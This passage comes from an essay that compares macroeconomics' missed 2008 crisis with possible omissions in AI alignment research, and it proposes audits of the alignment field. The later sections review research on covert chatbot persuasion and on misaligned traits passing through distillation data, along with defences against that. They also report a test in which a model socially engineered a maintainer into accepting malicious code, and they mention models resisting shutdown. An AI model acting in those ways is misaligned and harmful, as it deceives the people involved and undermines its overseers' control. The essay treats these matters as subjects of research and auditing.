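The New York Fed's model forecast too quick a return to normal, which is the kind of fault Storm would expect from a framework built around a stable economy. Adding finance largely fixed this without abandoning the framework, which supports Christiano and his co-authors. But the fix improved forecasts of a slow recovery after a crisis, and no DSGE model has a comparable record of warning of a run before it happens. The defenders also rely on the best recent research, while a blind spot depends on which models people use for advice, and a central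 bank's models can be many years behind that research.

### Who reviews research, and who interprets it

David Colander, who helped write the 2009 attack on academic economists, thought the way economists used their models was a bigger problem than the models themselves. He made this argument to a committee of the US House of Representatives in September 2009. In his written evidence, *Testimony of David Colander* (2009), he said that universities train "show dogs" when the country needs "hunting dogs". A student at a leading graduate school had told him that monetary and fiscal policy were not abstract enough for a macroeconomics course.

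He made two proposals for the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. First, it should include people besides economists, such as physicists, statisticians and representatives of business and government, when it reviews grant applications in economics. He argued that specialists who review only one another end up reinforcing shared beliefs. Second, it should fund researchers who interpret models instead of building them. These researchers would need what he called a consumer's knowledge of theory, along with knowledge of institutions and older literature, and they would attach warnings about what each model could not be used for.

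Whether the first proposal would help depends on who the outsiders are. Someone who had arranged short-term loans for a shadow bank might have asked what happens in the model when lenders don't renew them. A mathematician might have been stricter about technique and no more curious about banks than the economists were, which would have strengthened the preference for precise work that Akerlof describes.

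The second proposal fits the failure of 2008 better, because economists had already written about runs and credit, but few of them had the job of asking what the standard model lacked. Colander was independent of government, but as a witness he could only propose his two ideas, not carry them out. The problem he described was still present at the Bank of England fifteen years later. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that staff had too little time to maintain and test the Bank's models because they were busy producing the next forecast. He recommended that the Bank promote people for building expertise in one area, so that they would not have to change fields to advance.

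### The IMF answers its evaluators

The IMF's evaluators had much better access than Colander. They could interview staff and read documents closed to the public. Their office is independent of the IMF's managers, but the Executive Board, which represents member governments, decides which of their recommendations to adopt.

IMF staff agreed with the 2011 evaluation's broad recommendations but not with its diagnosis. In a reply that the IMF Independent Evaluation Office printed with the evaluation, they objected that "groupthink" was as much a description as an explanation. They said they had considered contrary views and wrongly judged them weaker than the mainstream evidence. Most financial experts had also missed the crisis, and the few people the evaluators praised for foresight were themselves macroeconomists with American or British doctorates.

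This is a reasonable warning against expecting too much from a more varied staff, but it is weak evidence. If most of the economists whose opinions the evaluators reviewed had such doctorates, most of those who turned out to be right would have them too. The staff's argument about false alarms was stronger. If the IMF warned more readily, it would miss fewer crises but also predict more that never came, and governments might stop listening.

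The IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation* (2012) reports that the IMF had doubled its hiring of people with skills in finance, public budgets and debt. The IMF also promised to put a financial expert on the team for every country with a financial system large enough to threaten others, and to discuss risks more fully in its main forecasts. The Board rejected a separate unit for assessing risks, saying it would duplicate other new work. It also declined to require checks of the most important financial systems more often than every five years, or to expand outside reviews of the IMF's past advice. In a staff survey not long before, fewer than half of respondents thought the IMF was good at creating an environment where people could challenge traditional ways of doing things. According to the IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2012),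 when the Board discussed the plan that May, its chair acknowledged that some people thought these steps might not address the more fundamental problems.

Later evaluations found partial progress. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Surveillance Following the Crisis*, from 2014, reports that departments were working together somewhat better and that the IMF had greatly expanded its work on risks. But officials told the evaluators that the IMF's warnings about the euro crisis, and about the turmoil that followed when the Fed prepared to buy fewer bonds, had been neither timely nor clear. The evaluators also thought the IMF had told rich countries to cut their deficits too early, in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 the IMF's own researchers found that such cuts hurt growth more than it had assumed, and it began to recommend a slower pace, correcting the error within about two years.

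*IMF Financial Surveillance* (Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues, 2019) found that by 2019 the IMF's in-depth reviews of the largest financial systems were of high quality, but that the IMF still had too few people with deep financial expertise and that its budget for this work was only around its pre-crisis level of the mid-2000s. The IMF had been less successful at integrating financial analysis into its regular advice to each country. Some country reports mentioned finance as if "just to tick a box", according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Multilateral Surveillance*. The evaluators called this integration "a work in progress" in 2014, and again in the office's *Conclusions and Recommendations*.

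### Bernanke at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's governing body asked Bernanke to review its forecasting in July 2023, after inflation had far exceeded the Bank's forecasts. Two earlier official reviews, in 2012 and 2015, had also covered its forecasting. Bernanke had never worked for the Bank, but as a former chair of the Federal Reserve and one of the three economists behind the financial accelerator, he was an insider in the profession. Members of the Bank's evaluation office helped him.

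He had more access to the Bank than any academic critic could get. He spent three weeks there before its November 2023 interest rate decision and had special permission to attend the meetings where its Monetary Policy Committee set rates. He and his team also conducted about 60 interviews and compared the Bank with six other central banks.

The Bank's main model, COMPASS, is a DSGE model. Bernanke found that it had no detailed account of finance or energy, tended to predict that the economy would return to normal too quickly, and assumed that people always expect inflation of 2 percent in the long run. The staff knew about these faults and had stopped using it to work out the effects of changes in interest rates, for which they had a separate model that included households, companies and banks. By then they used COMPASS mainly to combine the results of other models and people's judgements.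 The Bank's advice in 2023 therefore took some account of finance, but the Bank had worked around its main model instead of repairing it.

Bernanke thought these workarounds could make people slower to notice that the economy had changed. Each quarter the staff adjusted the previous forecast a little and added new judgements to the old ones. Suppose a model understates wage growth by 1 percentage point and the committee adds 1 point by hand every quarter. The forecast looks right, so nobody has to find out what is wrong with the model until the error grows to 3 points.

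He made twelve recommendations. The Bank should replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it, and a new framework should include detailed models of finance, housing and energy. Staff should point out large forecast errors and trace their causes. The committee should also regularly consider and publish alternative scenarios, including some in which one of its main assumptions about the economy is wrong. These scenarios are the most useful recommendation against blind spots, because they make a committee plan for its model being wrong.

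The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve of the Bernanke review's recommendations. Outside economists were divided. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed the review for diplomatically exposing "deep-seated failings" and pointed out others. One of the responses collected by Aikman and Barwell (2024) in *The Bernanke Review* calls the review a huge missed opportunity in its title.

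### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The inflation that prompted Bernanke's review was the first large test of the reformed field. Inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in Britain, according to the Economics Observatory, and even higher in some other European countries. One can read the episode as bad luck or as a second failure of the same kind.

Bad luck may explain why forecasters misjudged inflation in 2021 and 2022. A pandemic closed businesses and disrupted supply chains, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. The price of natural gas in Britain rose by 520 percent between the start of 2021 and August 2022. No economic model could have predicted the pandemic or the war, so failing to predict them is not a blind spot. Bernanke found that all seven central banks he compared had made large errors at about the same time, which is consistent with a shock that hit all of them. The risk of lasting inflation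 was also known, since the IMF named it in July 2021 even while it expected price rises to fade. Inflation did fall quickly from the middle of 2022, though the IMF had at first expected it to return to its pre-pandemic range in most countries that year.

Bayoumi's account supports the harsher reading. He thinks the IMF identified the risk well but gave poor advice, telling central banks until the spring of 2022 that it was safe to wait as long as people's expectations of inflation stayed steady. In October 2021, the IMF simulated a disaster in which commodity prices jumped and supply problems dragged on, and put the chance of this happening at less than one in a thousand. Even in that scenario, it estimated that inflation in rich countries had less than a 10 percent chance of exceeding 5 percent in 2022, provided expectations held. Something close to the disaster happened, and inflation went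 well above 5 percent even though the usual measures of expectations held.

Two choices of data contributed to this. The IMF used the unemployment rate, as economists usually do, to judge how hard it was for employers to find workers, although there were unusually many vacancies for each unemployed person. It measured inflation expectations by asking professional forecasters, who mostly shared the central banks' confidence that inflation would return to target. Their forecasts were therefore not an independent check on that confidence. Bernanke wants the Bank of England to stop assuming that expectations always stay at 2 percent, but that alone would not have been enough, since inflation rose sharply while measured expectations hardly moved.

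Central banks' similar errors are also consistent with both readings, because either a common shock or common assumptions would produce them. Bernanke allows for this when he says that any faults of method belonged to central banks in general. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rerun the forecasts with the actual path of energy prices, a kind of test Bernanke recommends. If the errors nearly disappeared, the shock would explain them, and any that remained would point to the models or to people's judgement.

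The bank failures of early 2023 are harder to blame on bad luck. Central banks had bought huge quantities of bonds for years, which raised bond prices, and then raised interest rates fast. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth only about 80 percent of its face value once new bonds pay 4 percent. A bank with half its assets in such bonds loses a tenth of its assets, which can be all of its capital. Such losses brought down Silicon Valley Bank. The IMF had warned in April 2022 that rapid rate rises could cause financial trouble, but that October its stress tests led it to call rich countries' banks a "bright light". According to Bayoumi, the IMF's reports never explicitly mentioned losses on bonds.

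This omission is uncomfortably similar to the one in 2008, because it also concerns the connection between monetary policy and banks' balance sheets. The IMF still had separate teams writing about the economy and finance. They consulted each other, but nobody had to settle their differences. Bayoumi recommends that a single team write one short report. He has the benefit of hindsight, and the damage was far smaller than in 2008. Authorities rescued several banks, and economic activity stayed fairly strong.

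Macroeconomists have repaired part of the old omission. Some central banks now have models in which credit matters, and including it improved the New York Fed's forecasts. There is less evidence that the field has become good at finding new omissions before they do harm. The IMF's evaluation and Bernanke's review both followed a failure. In 2021 the missing pieces were again familiar. An oil shock had helped start the inflation of the 1970s, yet the Bank of England's main model still had no detailed energy sector.

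Tracing forecast errors, as Bernanke recommends, should help economists catch problems with mechanisms that cause small errors before they cause large ones. Energy prices change every month, for example, so a model that handles them badly will make routine errors that economists can trace. But leaving bank runs out of a model causes no errors until a run starts, so to find that omission in time, somebody has to look for it while the forecasts are still accurate.

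## How alignment research could be audited

A field audit is a deliberate check of what a research field covers, assumes and leaves out. Alignment researchers could do one before any failure, whereas economists mostly examined their field after it had failed. An audit takes time away from research, so the case for one depends on how likely a serious omission is. The comparison with macroeconomics is weaker evidence about that likelihood than it may seem.

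### How much the symptoms prove

A preference for tractable models, evidence from calm conditions, reliance on one family of models and groupthink all helped keep finance out of macroeconomic models, and each is present to some degree in alignment research. But all four also occur in successful fields. People rarely look for them there, because they investigate fields that went wrong, as macroeconomics did in 2008. Finding these causes in alignment research therefore doesn't show that it has a blind spot.

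Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 percent of research fields have a serious omission. The symptoms occur in 80 percent of the fields that have one and in 50 percent of those that don't. Among 100 fields, 30 have an omission, and 24 of these have the symptoms. Of the other 70, 35 have the symptoms too. The chance that a field with the symptoms has a serious omission is therefore

24 / (24 + 35) = 0.41

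The symptoms raise the probability of a blind spot from 30 to 41 percent, which is a reason to look for one but only weak evidence that it exists. The result depends heavily on the figure of 50 percent for the share of healthy fields that have the symptoms, and nobody can learn that share by studying only failures. If it were 20 percent, the probability would rise to 63 percent, and if it were 80 percent, the probability would stay at 30.

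The four causes tend to occur together, so it would also be a mistake to count them as separate pieces of evidence. Researchers who keep only the problems their methods can handle will probably end up with similar models, and then with similar opinions. If the causes were independent and each as strong as the symptoms in this example, together they would raise the probability to 74 percent.

### What insiders may never think of

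The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford gives a more general reason to expect omissions. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious rival theories that the evidence of the time already supported fairly well. He expects today's scientists to have the same weakness because, although their theories may be much better, he doubts that they are more imaginative than the best of their predecessors.

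Two other philosophers, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber, replied that a community can do things its individual members can't, and that scientific communities are now far larger and better organised. Stanford answers that the biggest changes in how science works have discouraged new ideas. The gentleman amateurs of the eighteenth century could study what they liked. Since the Second World War, most academic scientists have had to persuade a panel of peers before starting a project. In one survey, two-thirds of applicants to the National Science Foundation agreed that it was unlikely to fund risky exploratory research, because such proposals seldom got good reviews. In an experiment, reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments higher than studies of unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence.

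Stanford concedes that today's communities are almost certainly better at testing ideas, and that it is hard to weigh this improvement against the other changes. His evidence is mostly about American universities and medical research. Alignment research is a mixed case, because it is young and anyone can post an idea online without a grant, but a few companies and donors pay for much of the work.

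Stanford's argument implies a limit on what any audit by insiders can achieve, because auditors can check only the mechanisms on their list, and people with the same training will tend to leave out the same ones. Bank runs were easier to find than the unconceived theories Stanford describes, since economists had written about them for more than a century. Auditors can hope to find mechanisms that someone, inside or outside the field, has already thought of.

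Two groups that draw up their lists separately can also estimate how many mechanisms they have both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose insiders list 40 mechanisms, outsiders list 30, and 20 are on both lists. The outsiders found half of the insiders' mechanisms, which suggests that they found about half of all mechanisms, so the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50 different mechanisms, so about 10 are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because having read the same books increases the overlap between the lists, and the method can't count mechanisms that neither group could imagine.

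### A procedure

The economists' experience suggests six steps:

1. List mechanisms that could matter, drawing on other fields and on warnings that people have already given.
2. For each framework behind current advice, mark each mechanism as modelled, held fixed or absent.
3. Ask what evidence justified leaving it out.
4. Test it under stress, in conditions where it has a chance to operate.
5. If doubt remains, fund the cheapest study that could settle the matter.
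6. Publish the result, with a date for looking again.

Dung and Mai took the first two steps on a small scale when they compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions for failure. They derived those conditions mainly by examining the techniques critically, and they set aside how safety depends on organisations and society. This is a good way to find weak points in existing methods, but it is unlikely to find a mechanism that none of the methods' designers or critics has considered. An audit should therefore also ask epidemiologists, bank supervisors or accident investigators what they would worry about.

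The later steps may take more work for mechanisms marked absent in the second step, because studying them may require a new framework as well as new data.

If someone has looked for an effect in suitable conditions and found it small, the auditors can cross it off at the third step. If people have looked only in calm conditions, or not at all, the auditors test for it. A quick experiment with existing AI systems will often be enough.

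A study is decisive if its result would change what people do. Suppose the auditors give a mechanism a 20 percent chance of being important. A good study would find an effect 90 percent of the time if the mechanism is important and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. A positive result would raise their estimate to 69 percent, and a negative one would lower it to 3 percent. With a weaker study, for which the two figures are 60 and 40 percent, they would end up at 27 or 14 percent and probably carry on as before, so it would be a waste of money even at half the price.

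The review date matters because AI changes so quickly that an effect can be small one year and large the next. Dung and Mai make the related suggestion of keeping some alignment methods in reserve. If systems began to resist shutdown, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

### Who could do it

In his 2009 testimony, Colander pointed out that in John Stuart Mill's time, some economists built formal models while others practised political economy, which meant advising governments using models, judgement and common sense. He thinks economists did both jobs worse after merging them in the early twentieth century. An audit team would do the second job for alignment research. Its members would need to understand the frameworks well enough to see their assumptions, but their careers should not depend on extending those frameworks. Most members could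 come from other fields, with a few alignment researchers to explain the methods.

Choosing these people is harder than describing them. *Reform Resistance Paradox* examines why scientific institutions change so little despite having so much evidence of their own faults and so many proposals for reform. One of its four explanations, all presented as exploratory, is bias in who gets to do the reforming. This explanation is easy to believe, since the obvious people to review a field are those who have done well in it. An outside body could instead draw some of the team by lot from a pool of qualified candidates.

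The team would also need several years of funding in advance, from more than one source, because a single donor funds so much of the field. It should be free to publish without the approval of funders or companies. Bernanke's review of the Bank of England shows that an outsider can learn a lot with full access, and that a review has more effect when the institution must answer it in public.

Stanford's remedy is to fund science in more varied ways, such as by awarding prizes or by giving grants to people instead of projects. A prize for the best-documented omission would suit an audit because someone outside the field could win it, and the organisers would pay only if somebody found an omission.

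### Slow change in users' beliefs

Many people now talk to the same chatbot every day. If it slightly favored one side whenever politics came up, it might change their views over months without their noticing. An auditor would note that the usual frameworks omit this mechanism, because people judge a chatbot's answers on the spot and tests before release are short.

There was good reason to put AI persuasion on the list. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views about 5 points further than the experts did, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* But conversations in such studies are meant to persuade, unlike ordinary use. Evidence from such unusually intense exposure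 could make persuasion look more dangerous than it is, the opposite of the mistake economists made when they took evidence from calm years as a sign of safety.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the missing test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

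A small estimate is reassuring only if it is fairly precise. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect of the covert chatbot could then be as large as 0.12, still only a third of the effect of one open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the margin.

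This should lower the auditors' concern considerably, because the experiment gave the mechanism a real chance to operate. The result is consistent with Tadepalli, who looked for signs that AI was changing minds on a large scale outside experiments and found none, and with Simon (2026), who thinks in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn an ability to persuade into real influence.

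It doesn't fully remove the concern. One point can decide a close election, and if the effect kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 6 or 7 points in a year, though nobody knows whether it would. The study also covered only one kind of belief, and the average opinion can stay the same while people become less sure of it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. But the researchers had instructed that AI to change how strongly people held their views, so ordinary chatbots may not have the same effect.

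Persuading one well-placed person is a different mechanism and should be listed separately. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes how a model in the institute's own testing, while trying to solve a security challenge, used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted.

For covert political influence, the auditors could publish the finding "small in a fair test" and check again in a year. Velez and colleagues expect little harm partly because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so the auditors should check sooner if chatbots start to raise political subjects themselves.

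### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a side effect called subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that hinted at the animal. A second copy of the same model, trained on these numbers, then named that animal as its favourite more often. Misaligned behaviour could spread this way too. If this happens widely, a fault in one model could reach its successors through data that looks harmless.

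An audit in 2024 would probably have missed this mechanism, because hardly anyone would have thought to list it. Researchers have since tested it in several ways, and the case for concern has weakened and then strengthened again.

They went down in June 2026, when Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that takes less computation because it leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the wording of the model's instructions. In one case, a model that had picked up a preference for wolves mentioned them 50 percent of the time when its instructions matched those used in training, but only 13 percent of the time with no instructions.

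Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) then reproduced the effect independently in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but found it uneven. They also tried to pass on a liking for particular politicians. A Qwen model trained on data from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a model trained on neutral data. But models chose some animals less often after training that should have promoted them, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect.

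The concern rose again in October, when Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect even when they trained all the weights, and between models that had started from different weights. They ran thousands of trials and counted how often the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparison model. In the last row, the two models come from different families, Pythia and OLMo, while the other rows are all for Pythia.

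| Teacher and student | Trials above every comparison model | Median increase in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce such results. For example, when starting weights and data order both differed, chance would seldom put more than about 2 percent of trials above every comparison model. But the effect is much weaker between unrelated models, so a company takes a greater risk when it trains a model on the output of that model's close relatives than on the output of a rival's model. Most of the models in these trials were tiny by commercial standards, and neither this study nor the one by Nief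 and colleagues can establish what happens in the largest ones.

Defences are improving as well. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, reduced the share of malicious responses that a student picked up from 29.55 to 6.45 percent by limiting how far training could push it towards the unwanted trait. Their method requires the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, tried to do without that knowledge. They train copies of a model on several datasets from one teacher and look for a change that is nearly the same every time. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, the suspect direction is proportional to

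S⁻¹Δ̄

Suppose the trait changes by 1.05, 0.90 and 1.05 across three datasets, and a useful skill changes by 2, 5 and 8. On average, the skill changes five times as much. But dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the trait stands out. Developers can then exaggerate the change in the model and check which topics appear in its output. The method found the hidden animal preferences in Egan and colleagues' tests. They call it a screening procedure because it always returns some direction, even when no hidden trait exists.

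An auditor would therefore not rule out this mechanism, but could narrow the question to whether traits pass between successive models from one company. The cheapest decisive study is for a company to give a teacher model a harmless quirk, run its normal training process and check whether the next model has the quirk. Only the companies can run this study. Van der Weijden and colleagues report that outsiders can no longer even repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because the service for retraining it has closed.

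### Reviews that already exist

Several bodies already review AI, but none has the job of looking for what alignment research leaves out. The International AI Safety Report comes closest. It assesses the published evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Dung and Mai quote its 2025 edition as concluding that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". But people who summarise the literature tend to overlook what it lacks. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also issued a first assessment, its *Preliminary Report*.

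Government institutes mostly test products. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the American government's request, so that officials could assess its abilities. The UK's institute has gone further by studying what AI can persuade people to do. That is a good example of research on a neglected mechanism, but it isn't a check of the whole field.

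The newest reviewers will be outside auditors hired by AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety", and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

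These auditors could do a lot of good, but they will examine companies and their models. An auditor who checked in 2006 whether a bank was following its own risk model might well have found no problems. If standards for AI companies come from current research, a company can meet all of them and still be exposed to risks the research omits. The quickest improvement would be to have an existing body look for such omissions. The International AI Safety Report, for example, could list the mechanisms that no major framework includes, with the evidence for leaving out each one.

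### What an audit would cost

An audit would take a modest amount of work. If each of the roughly 1,250 people in AI safety spent two days answering questions, that would take about 11 person-years. Ten full-time auditors working for a year would bring the total to 21 person-years, or 1.7 percent of the field's annual work. The effect on research could be larger than that, because the people auditors most want to question are often the busiest.

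False alarms would probably be a bigger problem. Suppose the auditors list 50 mechanisms, of which 5 are serious omissions, and their first check flags 80 percent of the serious ones and 20 percent of the rest. They would flag 4 real omissions and 9 false alarms. If each follow-up study takes one person two years, checking all 13 would take 26 person-years. That would be well worth the time if one of the omissions were as important as bank runs, but not if all four were minor. A long run of false alarms would also make people stop listening, as IMF staff feared.

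Audits can also turn into paperwork. Stanford writes that when the National Science Foundation wanted more "transformative" research, it urged reviewers to support such work and made applicants and reviewers comment on how transformative each proposal might be. But the same kind of panels still chose which proposals to fund, so he sees little reason to expect different choices. An alignment audit could likewise become paperwork if companies learned to fill in the "evidence for leaving it out" column with a standard sentence.

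It would help to change the auditors regularly and keep a public count of what each audit changed. Audits should move some mechanisms down the list, as happened with covert political persuasion, as well as moving others up, because auditors who never cross anything off are probably not testing very hard. If two or three audits in a row change no test, grant or release decision, the field should stop holding them and return the auditors to research.
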